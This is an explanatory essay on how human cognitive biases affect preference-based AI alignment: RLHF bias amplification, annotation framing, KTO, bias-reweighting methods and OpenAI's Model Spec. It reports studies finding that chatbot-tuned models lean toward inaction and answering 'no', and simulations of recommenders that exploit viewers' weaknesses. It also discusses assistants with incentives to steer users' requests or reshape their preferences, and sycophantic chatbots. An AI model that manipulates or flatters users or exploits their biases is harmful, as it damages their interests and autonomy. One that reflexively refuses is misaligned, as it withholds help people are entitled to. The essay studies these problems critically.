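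When developers train the language model to score well, they add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. If r(y) is the reward model's score for output y, and P₀(y) is the probability that the starting model produces it, then perfect training would make the new probability proportional to:

P₀(y) × exp(r(y) / c)

The constant c sets the strength of the penalty.

Bias enters when annotators compare outputs, and training can then amplify it. Suppose three-quarters of annotators pick a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one. The reward model will score the wrong answer ln 3 ≈ 1.1 higher. If the starting model gave both answers equally often and the KL penalty coefficient c is 0.1, a perfectly trained model would give the wrong answer 3^10 = 59,049 times as often as the correct one. Real training may stop well short of this, but a bias that affects three-quarters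 of the labels can still appear in nearly all of the outputs. Hiring more annotators wouldn't help if they shared the bias.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several errors of this kind. Annotators tend to find longer answers more helpful and to prefer fluent answers even when those answers are wrong. Developers can reduce these errors by controlling for length or asking experts to check the facts. But the textbook adds that one user may want a detailed answer that another finds too long, so some comparisons have no single correct result.

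### How the question changes the answer

Developers have to decide who the annotators are, what instructions to give them and how to combine conflicting answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that developers make these decisions in very different ways, often without fully explaining why.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested how much people's stated preferences depend on how the question is asked. They taught participants a simple game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 points for reaching its destination. The participants then compared pairs of short paths. They all knew the scoring rules, but could sensibly apply them in more than one way.

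For example, one path might collect two coins in three moves, for a total of −1, and leave the vehicle six moves from its destination. Another might collect no coins in three moves, for a total of −3, but leave the vehicle only two moves away. The first path earns more points along the way, but the second is the better decision because it leads to a final score of 45 (−3 − 2 + 50) rather than 43 (−1 − 6 + 50).

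The researchers asked some participants "Which path do you prefer?" and others which path had "better immediate outcomes". The second wording moved people's answers towards the points earned along the way, and the effect was small but statistically significant. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, a different wording changed people's answers significantly, but towards a standard the researchers hadn't intended.

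Displaying extra information had a clearer effect. When the researchers showed how many points each path earned, or how far it fell short of the best possible play, people's answers became more consistent with that number, although nobody had told them to use it.

The experiments on wording had only nine or ten people per condition, and judging a vehicle's path is different from judging an essay. The participants' goal stayed the same throughout, so the results show that a question can change how people apply a goal, not that it can give them a new one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this influence on people's judgements as an opportunity. If an algorithm assumes that people judge paths in a certain way, developers can word the question or train annotators so that they judge them that way.

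It is harder to know what annotators are judging when they compare texts. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that RLHF is partly a form of survey research, because developers collect, filter and combine people's judgements. They find that current practice falls short of that field's standards. For example, developers don't adequately establish that their questions measure what they are supposed to measure, or define which population the annotators represent.

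D'Alonzo and colleagues also compare RLHF to content moderation, because it determines which outputs a company permits. Developers tell annotators what counts as good behaviour, then filter out or average away their disagreements. An annotator who follows the instructions may pick an output they personally like less. The label then shows the company's ranking as the annotator understood it, rather than the ranking they would reveal in their own choices or the one they would endorse.

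Some labels may not reflect a preference the annotator already had. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often answer without having an opinion, or construct a preference on the spot. Removing annotators with highly inconsistent answers from two RLHF datasets reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

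Errors that cancelled out would have affected the averages much less. However, the inconsistent annotators may also have held different views about harm, so carelessness may not explain the whole change. Removing these annotators could make the data more reliable but less representative.

### Biases in models' moral choices

If RLHF passes on people's biases, those biases should appear in the trained models. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) looked for omission bias, which is the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing. They also looked for a tendency to answer "no" however the question is phrased.

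404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example. You are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. Do you leave the call to help? Do you stay on the call rather than help? Answering "no" to both questions is a contradiction.

Cheung and colleagues gave 13 moral dilemmas to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and to 285 people from a representative US sample. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Unlike people, they also leaned towards answering "no". Both patterns persisted when the researchers reworded the dilemmas and when they used everyday problems from Reddit.

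*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested omission bias with 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. The friend is waiting for your instruction in the first version, and will go ahead unless you stop them in the second. Someone who answers "no" to both leaves the deer to suffer in the first case and lets it die quickly in the second, so the answers reflect a preference for doing nothing rather than a view about the deer.

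Larger models in the same family showed less omission bias. The smaller Llama 3.1 model chose inaction in both versions of the dilemma in 49% of pairs, compared with 11% for the larger one. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in only 6% of pairs, but it chose to act in both versions in 23%, which is just as inconsistent. These rates overstate how common the problem is, because Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which different moral theories disagreed. Omission bias averaged about 12% on the dilemmas they left out and 30% on those they kept.

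Newer models are still inconsistent, though in more varied ways. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, notes that a model may answer "no" because it rejects the proposal, because it favours the word "no", or because "no" comes last on the list of answers. Huang varied these features separately in 1.35 million trials with ten models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning switched off, had the largest apparent bias, but almost all of it came from the word and its position. GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, looked almost unbiased when Huang simply reversed the question, but that test hid a strong tendency towards the affirmative verdict.

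Every model configuration that Huang tested had at least one such bias. But the decisions that models stated in their own words matched their separate ratings of the options fairly well, with a typical correlation of 0.87. Much of the inconsistency therefore came from the form of the answer, and a more stable judgement could usually be found.

Cheung and colleagues investigated the cause by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained only to predict text did not show the two biases, nor did one that other researchers had trained further on data from psychology experiments. The version tuned for use as a chatbot showed both strongly. Maier told Dolan (2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*) that the biases came from efforts to make the model behave as the company and its users thought a good chatbot should.

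This is good evidence that chatbot training matters, but it doesn't show that annotators passed on their own biases. The people in the study did not lean towards "no", so a model could hardly have learned that tendency by copying people like them. Annotators may have rewarded cautious answers, and the model may have extended that caution to questions where it made no sense. The comparison can't confirm this, because it doesn't separate the annotators' judgements from the rest of the chatbot training.

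Other biases seem to begin earlier, in the initial training on text. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two models trained on different text and further trained each one separately on both models' sets of example instructions and answers. Across 32 biases, models that shared their initial text were more alike than models that shared their instructions. Instruction training could still raise or lower a bias score. On a scale from −1 to 1, one model's certainty effect rose from 0.09 to 0.17 after training on its original instructions, while the other's fell from 0.00 to −0.13.

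Itzhak and colleagues studied small models and did not use comparisons between outputs, so their results don't contradict those of Cheung and colleagues. But their results do suggest that a model would still have some biases even if the annotators' comparisons had none.

### Prospect theory as a training objective

Kahneman and Tversky's work has also influenced training methods. Ethayarajh and colleagues named their method Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). Annotators only have to label each output as good or bad, rather than compare two outputs. KTO trains the language model directly on these labels, without a separate reward model.

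For an output y, KTO first calculates how much training has changed the output's probability:

g = ln(P(y) / P₀(y))

P(y) is the output's current probability and P₀(y) is its probability before this training. The value of the output is then:

v = λ_D × σ(κ × (g − z)) if the label is good

v = λ_U × σ(κ × (z − g)) if the label is bad

Here σ(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), as in the Boltzmann formula for two options. The reference point z is roughly the average of g over the outputs the model currently produces. The constant κ controls how quickly the value levels off. The weight λ is λ_D for good outputs and λ_U for bad ones. Training minimises the average of λ − v, which pushes the model towards good outputs and away from bad ones.

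Suppose κ is 0.1, z is 0 and both weights are 1. A good output starts with a value of 0.5. Making it 1,000 times more likely raises its value to 0.67, and a further 1,000-fold increase raises it only to 0.80.

KTO uses the reference point from prospect theory and the idea that changes matter less the further they are from it. It leaves out probability weighting because annotators don't see how likely each output was. It also replaces the 1992 value function with the logistic function, σ, because the original exponent made training unstable.

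Loss aversion is optional. By default λ_D and λ_U, the weights on each good and bad output, are both 1. In most of their experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues got the best results when good outputs had between one and one and a half times the total weight of bad ones. That is closer to loss tolerance than to loss aversion, although they suggest giving bad outputs more weight when the aim is to prevent outputs such as toxic language.

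KTO worked well in its developers' tests, which compared it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. In one experiment, a model trained with KTO solved 53.5% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 40.0% for one trained with DPO. Without the reference point, KTO's score fell to 49.5%, so this part of the design seems to help.

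But this success is weak evidence about human values. A gain in prospect theory is something a person receives, such as money, while a gain in KTO is a change in how likely a model is to produce some text. The formula could be useful for training even if annotators don't judge text the way prospect theory describes. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that the value function for money is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text".

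"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" offers a more technical explanation for some of KTO's success. Because the logistic function σ levels off, the method learns little from a supposedly good output that the model has become very unlikely to produce, and such an output may be mislabelled. This helps with occasional errors but not with shared biases. When annotators contradict each other and the weights on good and bad outputs are equal, KTO favours the majority, so if three-quarters of them prefer a confident wrong answer, KTO trains the model to give that answer.

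Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when labels are simply good or bad, or when comparisons are noisy, and DPO when comparisons are mostly consistent. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) adapts KTO to image generators, and *MR-Align* (2025) uses it to make reasoning models more factually accurate. KTO has become a practical option for certain kinds of data, but it is not a way to correct the biases that Kahneman and Tversky described.

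### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, by Tiffany Horter and colleagues, takes a more direct approach. A second language model, the judge, estimates the probability D that a bias influenced an annotator's choice. The algorithm then sets β for that comparison:

β = σ(k × (θ − D))

The threshold θ determines how suspicious a choice must be before it loses half its weight, and k determines how sharply the weight falls. In the main experiment, θ was 0.40 and k was 30, so a choice with a D of 0.3 had a β of 0.95, while one with a D of 0.5 had a β of 0.05. These settings come close to discarding the choices that the judge rates as biased.

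The calculation works only if β differs between labels. Suppose three annotators choose a biased answer and one chooses the sound answer. If every label has the same β, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is:

r(biased) − r(sound) = ln 3 / β

This is positive for any β, so the biased answer always gets the higher score. Lowering β for everyone widens the gap. But if the labels have different βs, the sound answer scores higher whenever the β of the one sound label is more than three times the β of each biased label.

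Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions about 29 biases from a benchmark by Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. For each question, they paired a correct answer with a biased one and simulated the annotators' labels. Before any of this training, the language model answered correctly 42.4% of the time. The table shows its accuracy afterwards.

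| Biased labels for each sound label | Ordinary training (β = 1) | Training with variable β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When biased labels outnumbered sound ones three to one, ordinary training nearly eliminated correct answers, while the new method made them more common than before training. No other fixed value of β did better than 1, as expected from the formula for the gap. In a smaller experiment, Horter and colleagues also tried lowering β for questions likely to provoke a bias, whichever answer the annotator chose. This also failed, because it reduced the weight of sound and biased answers equally.

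The improvement depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 biases where the judge identified the biased answer more than 85% of the time, variable β improved accuracy by more than 80 percentage points over ordinary training. For the four where the judge was right less than 55% of the time, the improvement was at most one point. To improve the judge's accuracy, Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases on which it was consistently wrong, and reversed its verdicts for them.

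When the judge is confident, the annotators have very little influence. If it gives the biased answer a D of 0.7 and the sound one a D of 0.3, a label for the sound answer has a β more than 7,000 times as large as a label for the biased one. The sound answer would still score higher if thousands of annotators chose the other. The method is therefore better described as replacing some human judgements with the judge's than as recovering what the annotators really thought. That may be an improvement when the judge is right, but simulated annotators can't show whether real people would endorse the result.

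It also requires a correct answer. Itzhak and colleagues explain that the benchmark measures bias by comparing answers to a neutral question with answers to one that contains, for example, an arbitrary number. Horter and colleagues treated the option that this measure rated least biased as correct. This is reasonable for anchoring, since most people would agree that an arbitrary number shouldn't affect their answer.

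The disease problem has no neutral version, because one wording describes the outcomes as lives saved and the other as deaths. A judge might correctly detect that each wording influenced people's choices, but this doesn't show which ranking to restore. Lowering β equally for both wordings would leave the conflict unchanged. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues more generally that correcting a cognitive bias requires deciding how to fix it.

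Loss aversion, which the benchmark includes as a bias, raises a similar problem. The judge could discount Ruth's considered refusal of the coin toss along with Carol's mistaken one, and the method would then remove a preference that Ruth stands by.

Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences that biases can hide, but they acknowledge "the risk of paternalism when we allow an LLM to determine truth" against people's explicit feedback. They defend their approach by saying that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defence in the Linda problem, where the popular answer breaks a rule that hardly anyone rejects. It justifies overruling Ruth only if her aversion to losses is a mistake, and the experiments haven't shown that.

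## Whether irrationality undermines preferences as a target for AI

If Ruth has thought about the coin toss and still refuses it, an AI system that is meant to satisfy her preferences fails when it overrules her. When a person's answer keeps changing with the wording of the question, even after they have thought it over, it is less clear that they have a preference for the system to satisfy.

### The argument that irrationality only complicates learning

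In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that machines should aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and learn about them mainly from human behaviour. Evans and colleagues' algorithm, which inferred people's tastes together with their impatience and false beliefs, fits the same plan. The plan relies on an argument like this:

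1. People have rankings that they would stand by, and they have them before anyone asks.
2. Biases distort people's choices in regular ways, so the choices don't always match the rankings.
3. An observer with enough evidence and an accurate model of the distortions could work back to the rankings.
4. Irrationality therefore makes preferences harder to learn, but they remain the right target.

Good evidence supports premise 2 in some cases. People who made the wrong bet about Linda still wanted the $10, and everyone took the better combination of gambles once the amounts were added up.

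Premise 3 needs more than behaviour, since behaviour alone can't separate preferences from biases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and memory. Unlike a list of known biases, this assumption helps researchers predict new ones. It also excludes the person who plans backwards, because no shortage of time would make someone pursue the opposite of what they want. And it gives more weight to decisions made after longer thought. If Carol refused the bet in two seconds and Ruth took two minutes, a system would have some reason to give Ruth's decision more weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues claim only that this may solve the problem, and their caution seems right, because an observer can't directly see how much effort a decision takes.

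Premise 1 is the weakest. In the disease problem, people's answers still conflicted after they reread both versions. A defender could reply that they had a ranking which neither version revealed, but it is hard to say what would count against that claim if conflicting answers after careful thought do not.

### When the description decides

The opposing argument starts from choices like those in the disease problem:

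1. In some choices, the description or the procedure decides which option a person picks, and further thought doesn't change this.
2. A person who chooses in this way had no ranking of those options beforehand.
3. An AI system that talks to people chooses many of the descriptions they see.
4. The system can therefore produce the preference that it then satisfies, so satisfying it doesn't show that the system has served the person.

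Suppose an AI adviser gives each person whichever disease programme they choose. If it describes the programmes by lives saved, 72% choose the certain option. If it describes them by deaths, 78% choose the gamble. Everyone gets what they chose either way, so the adviser can't decide which description to use by counting satisfied preferences. Now suppose the adviser must pick one programme for the whole group and scores a point for each person who agrees. It would score slightly higher by describing deaths, because 78% would agree with its choice rather than 72%, but the higher score is no reason to think people want the gamble.

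Premise 2 is too strong. Preference reversals between bets, for example, may only show that people are bad at pricing. Framing also affects only some people, perhaps 30% in the two-stage game, so the argument covers fewer choices than a list of framing effects might suggest. But an adviser with millions of users could still influence many decisions, especially if it could tailor its wording to each person.

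Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a similar incentive in mathematical terms. Suppose an assistant's reward R depends on the state of the world, s, and on the context, c, such as the user's current request. If the assistant maximises its total reward over time, its utility is:

U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T)

If an assistant scores 10 for each easy request and 4 for each hard one, it scores 50 for five easy requests and 20 for five hard ones. It then has a reason to persuade the user to ask for easier things, even though it serves each request as well as it can.

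Their remedy, which builds on the philosopher Elliott Thornley's work, is to give the assistant preferences only within a fixed sequence of contexts. It would rank different ways of handling five hard requests, but wouldn't rank handling hard requests against handling easy ones, so it would have no reason to steer the user towards either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to build this in at scale. In the framing case, the remedy would remove the adviser's motive for choosing one description of the disease programmes over the other. The adviser would still have to choose a description, but would have no preference to guide the choice.

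### Exploiting a person's biases

Better models of human error carry a risk of their own, because a system that can correct for someone's biases can also predict how to trigger them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a system that recommends one video a day from a choice of 1,000 and earns a point if the viewer watches to the end. Five features of each video, such as its genre and story, matter to viewers' enjoyment. Five others are tricks, such as cliffhangers. The chance that a viewer finishes a video is:

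P(finish) = exp(−a² − b²)

Here a is the distance between the video and the viewer's tastes, and b is the distance between the video's tricks and the viewer's weaknesses. Only a affects how much the video is worth to the viewer, compared with doing something else:

value = 10 − 100 × a²

For example, one video might have an a² of 0.05 and a b² of 0.75. It is worth 5 to the viewer, who has a 45% chance of finishing it. Another has an a² and b² of 0.13 each. It is worth −3, but the viewer has a 77% chance of finishing it. The system recommends the second video because the viewer is more likely to finish it, even though it leaves the viewer worse off.

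Gorman and Armstrong simulated 150 viewers. On average, a system with full information about viewers' tastes and weaknesses got them to finish about 77% of its videos, but left them worse off by about 2.4. A system that always picked the video closest to the viewer's tastes got them to finish only 46%, but left them better off by about 3.

They also tested systems that started with partial information and learned the rest. The system that started with information about viewers' tastes did the least harm at first, but its recommendations got worse for viewers as it learned their weaknesses. The one that started with information about their weaknesses did more harm at first and then improved a little. Every system whose only goal was to get videos finished moved towards the same average loss of 2.4.

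Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI that knows people's irrationalities is more dangerous than one that knows their values, and that AI should learn values directly instead of deducing them from behaviour and biases. Their simulation supports this for the early stages. In the long run, the system's goal mattered more than its initial knowledge, since even the system that started out knowing viewers' tastes ended up harming them. Learning values directly isn't simple either, because people's answers about their values can also depend on how the question is asked.

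The simulation also assumes that the tricks give viewers no enjoyment. Some people like cliffhangers, and a developer deciding whether a cliffhanger is a trick or a pleasure faces the same difficulty as with Ruth's dislike of losses.

Evidence from real systems is more limited. Gorman and Armstrong cite a 2018 field experiment in which some clicks came from people who were having trouble finding what they wanted. A system that maximised clicks would have encouraged more such clicks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues displayed numbers to steer people's stated preferences and so improve training data, but a designer with bad aims could use the same method. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports growing criticism of chatbots that flatter their users. These cases suggest the danger is real, although none of them involves a system that identified a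 particular person's biases and exploited them.

### Preferences that change during the interaction

An AI system can also affect what people want long after a conversation ends. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that most alignment research wrongly treats preferences as fixed. They separate preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. All of these can change, and they can conflict at any given moment. One of their examples is a casual listener who becomes an obsessed fan after a weekend of YouTube recommendations.

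Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. A change of wording should also sway those preferences most easily. Someone might pick an option because of how it was described, grow to like it, and then choose it however it is described. Their preference would then be stable, and they might sincerely stand by it, even though it began with the wording.

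Standard training methods don't follow such changes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that developers who use RLHF or direct preference optimisation collect people's judgements at one time, and the deployed model keeps optimising for those judgements while its users change.

Updating the snapshot would also require deciding which preferences should count when an assistant can change them. Suppose a woman values an evening of reading at 6 and an evening of videos at 4. After a month of skilful recommendations, she values reading at 3 and videos at 8. If the assistant maximises her satisfaction at the time, changing her preferences counts as an improvement, from 6 to 8. By her original values, it has replaced an evening worth 6 with one worth 4. Her preferences were clear both before and after the change.

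Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that when people's preferences change because they learn something, an AI assistant can aim for what they would want if they were better informed. That doesn't help with someone who takes up an art form in order to come to appreciate it, or someone who stops wanting what an oppressive society denies them. Their later preferences are not better informed than their earlier ones. Adding up satisfaction over a lifetime wouldn't settle which preferences to follow, since someone would have to decide how much weight to give each period of the person's life.

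Kanwal and Tran therefore propose judging AI systems by how they influence people's preferences. They want those preferences to develop coherently, from good information, without manipulation, and with the person's endorsement on reflection. They don't want to eliminate influence, and note that schools and public health campaigns shape preferences on purpose. One advantage of the proposal is that a system gets no credit merely because its user ends up satisfied. But a thorough manipulator could produce endorsement as well as satisfaction, so the proposal needs another way to recognise manipulation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Micah Carroll and others that found no obvious way to separate legitimate changes of preference from illegitimate ones.

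### Treating different choices differently

The two arguments can both be right, but about different choices. If a person makes the same choice however the options are described, as the wine shopper does at $4, an assistant can act on that preference. If the choice changes with the description but the person settles on one answer after seeing both descriptions, the assistant can use that answer. If they can't settle on one, the assistant needs a standard other than their preference between those options.

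This is the most plausible of the three positions, but how far it favours each side depends on how many choices are stable, and nobody has a good estimate of that. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites two experiments by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl in which about half of the participants made choices that didn't fit standard models of rational preference. That figure is a share of participants, so it doesn't measure what share of choices are stable. Framing experiments don't give a good estimate either, because researchers pick problems they expect to produce an effect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people are usually willing to trade their values off against each other in narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. If Slovic is right that people construct preferences mainly when choices are important, complex and unfamiliar, unstable choices may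 be a small share of all choices but a large share of those that matter most.

Testing whether preferences stay stable when options are reworded can give misleading results. A system that always uses the same description will record perfectly consistent choices, so someone other than the system should pick the descriptions. They should also run the test before the system has had much influence, because a preference that the system created may pass. Even then, passing is only evidence of a settled ranking, since there is always another wording to try.

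### Objections to preferences themselves

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the trouble goes beyond bias. They use the term preferentist for an approach to alignment built on four ideas:

- People's behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of their preferences.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and developers should design AI systems to do so.
- An AI system serves one person by satisfying that person's preferences.
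- An AI system serves many people by satisfying their combined preferences.

They accept that the approach can work for narrow tasks, but reject it as a general account of alignment. Part of their criticism of rational choice as a description of people concerns biases, but the rest would apply even to someone who made no errors. For example, a reward function that adds up scores for separate moments can't easily represent the value of keeping a promise, because that value depends on what the person said earlier.

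A single score also implies that a person can compare any two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, a $1,000 grant for staying should make that person prefer to stay, but it might well not do so.

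Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a preference records that one option ranks above another, but not why. They propose modelling a decision in three stages: a person evaluates the options by several standards, such as freedom and security, weighs these evaluations against each other as far as they can, and then acts. This is useful for thinking about framing, because a description may change how someone weighs freedom against security without changing how free or secure they think each option is. A system that learned only the final choices would then get conflicting data, but one that learned the separate evaluations would still have consistent data about those.

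Their criticism of expected utility as a norm starts with completeness. The usual defence of completeness is another money-pump argument. Suppose the person in the example has a place in the democratic country with the $1,000 grant. She has no preference between that and the secure country, so she might swap. She also has no preference between the secure country and the democratic one without the grant, so she might swap again and end up where she started, but $1,000 poorer. Thornley replies that she can avoid this by refusing any offer that is worse than something she has already turned down. She would then reject the final swap, and her incomplete preferences would not lose her any money.

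They add that the theory rules out very little, since even an agent that does nothing maximises some utility function. The theory can help people work out how to pursue their goals, but it can't help them decide what to value, including how much animals' lives matter or when a democracy should give up some equality for efficiency.

These arguments show that a person can lack a complete ranking without being irrational, but they don't excuse every inconsistency. For example, incomplete values can't explain why most students chose a combination of gambles that was $10 worse whatever happened.

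### Standards that fit a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want developers to align each AI system with standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. They think RLHF already works roughly like this, because annotators usually judge how well an answer meets some criterion, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, rather than report what they would want for themselves. Their comparisons are then evidence about the standard that the system should be aligned with.

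Asking annotators to judge answers against a criterion changes what counts as a bias in the data. If three-quarters of annotators pick a confident but wrong answer when the criterion is truthfulness, they have made a factual mistake, which a developer can correct without claiming to know what they really want. This helps less with a criterion such as harmlessness, because annotators may disagree about what the word covers.

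Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose AI assistant should aim to act as a good human assistant would. A good assistant stays uncertain about what a person wants and doesn't assume that a preference from one setting applies in another. When the options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice and doesn't pretend to know which is best. It also respects the person's deeper values, lets them develop without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others. It still has to learn each user's preferences, but satisfying them is only part of its task.

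Agreed standards can also override what a majority prefers. In one of their examples, most users would personally enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but developers might still give copyright holders a veto because users' enjoyment isn't the only consideration.

However, a role may not determine a single standard. Li points out that nurses may focus on caring for the whole patient and speaking up for them, while physicians may focus on accurate diagnosis and treatment. Someone would have to decide whose standard a hospital's AI assistant should follow. Li also warns that if communities have to work out and communicate their own values, those with weaker institutions may have less influence over the result.

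### Framing the standards

Written principles and role standards also come from people's judgements, which can depend on wording. Many people might agree that an assistant should let users make their own decisions, but some of the same people might say it shouldn't stand by while a user makes a serious mistake, even though both can describe the same policy. Relying on what people would endorse on reflection doesn't avoid the problem, since that can depend on the order in which they hear the arguments.

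*Collective alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave. They largely agreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how it wants its models to behave, and OpenAI changed parts of it where they didn't. Kanwal and Tran note that the wording and order of survey questions systematically affect the answers, so some of that agreement could depend on how OpenAI asked its questions.

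Still, public principles have an advantage over preferences that a system collects as it goes. People can write them slowly, compare several wordings, and argue about the result, and critics can object to the final text. An assistant that describes options to one user at a time can influence that user's answer without anyone else noticing. Written principles don't remove framing effects, but they can make it harder for the system to choose the frame in which people judge it.

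### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI updated the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and developers.

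Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passages on how instructions relate to what people value. OpenAI rejects both purely literal obedience and optimising for immediate approval, but it warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" would replace the person's judgement with its own. The model should consider how a user might respond to new information or a chance to think again. For example, it might point out that a user could regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

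Under this policy, a model would tell both Ruth and Carol what the coin toss is worth on average and let them choose again, so it wouldn't need to know in advance which of them had made a mistake. That makes the policy sensible when it's unclear whether a choice is an error.

Preferences work less well as a target when the description of the options determines the choice. For example, a model helping someone reflect on whether to send an angry email could say "You may regret this tomorrow" or "If you stay silent, nothing will change." Both could be true and relevant, but they could lead to different decisions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should approach questions objectively unless someone asks for a particular perspective, and shouldn't infer such a request from what they think the user wants to hear. This rule is aimed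 at flattery and gives less guidance when two accurate descriptions favour different options.

Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that in many of the examples OpenAI added, several principles support the same answer, so the examples don't show what a model should do in difficult cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

The policy still requires predicting preferences. An AI agent can't stop to ask about every step during a long task, so it has to estimate which steps the user would object to on reflection. If it uses these estimates to decide when to ask, it will sometimes interrupt unnecessarily or fail to raise a concern, but if it treats them as the user's decisions, it could send or delete an email without the user having chosen to do so.
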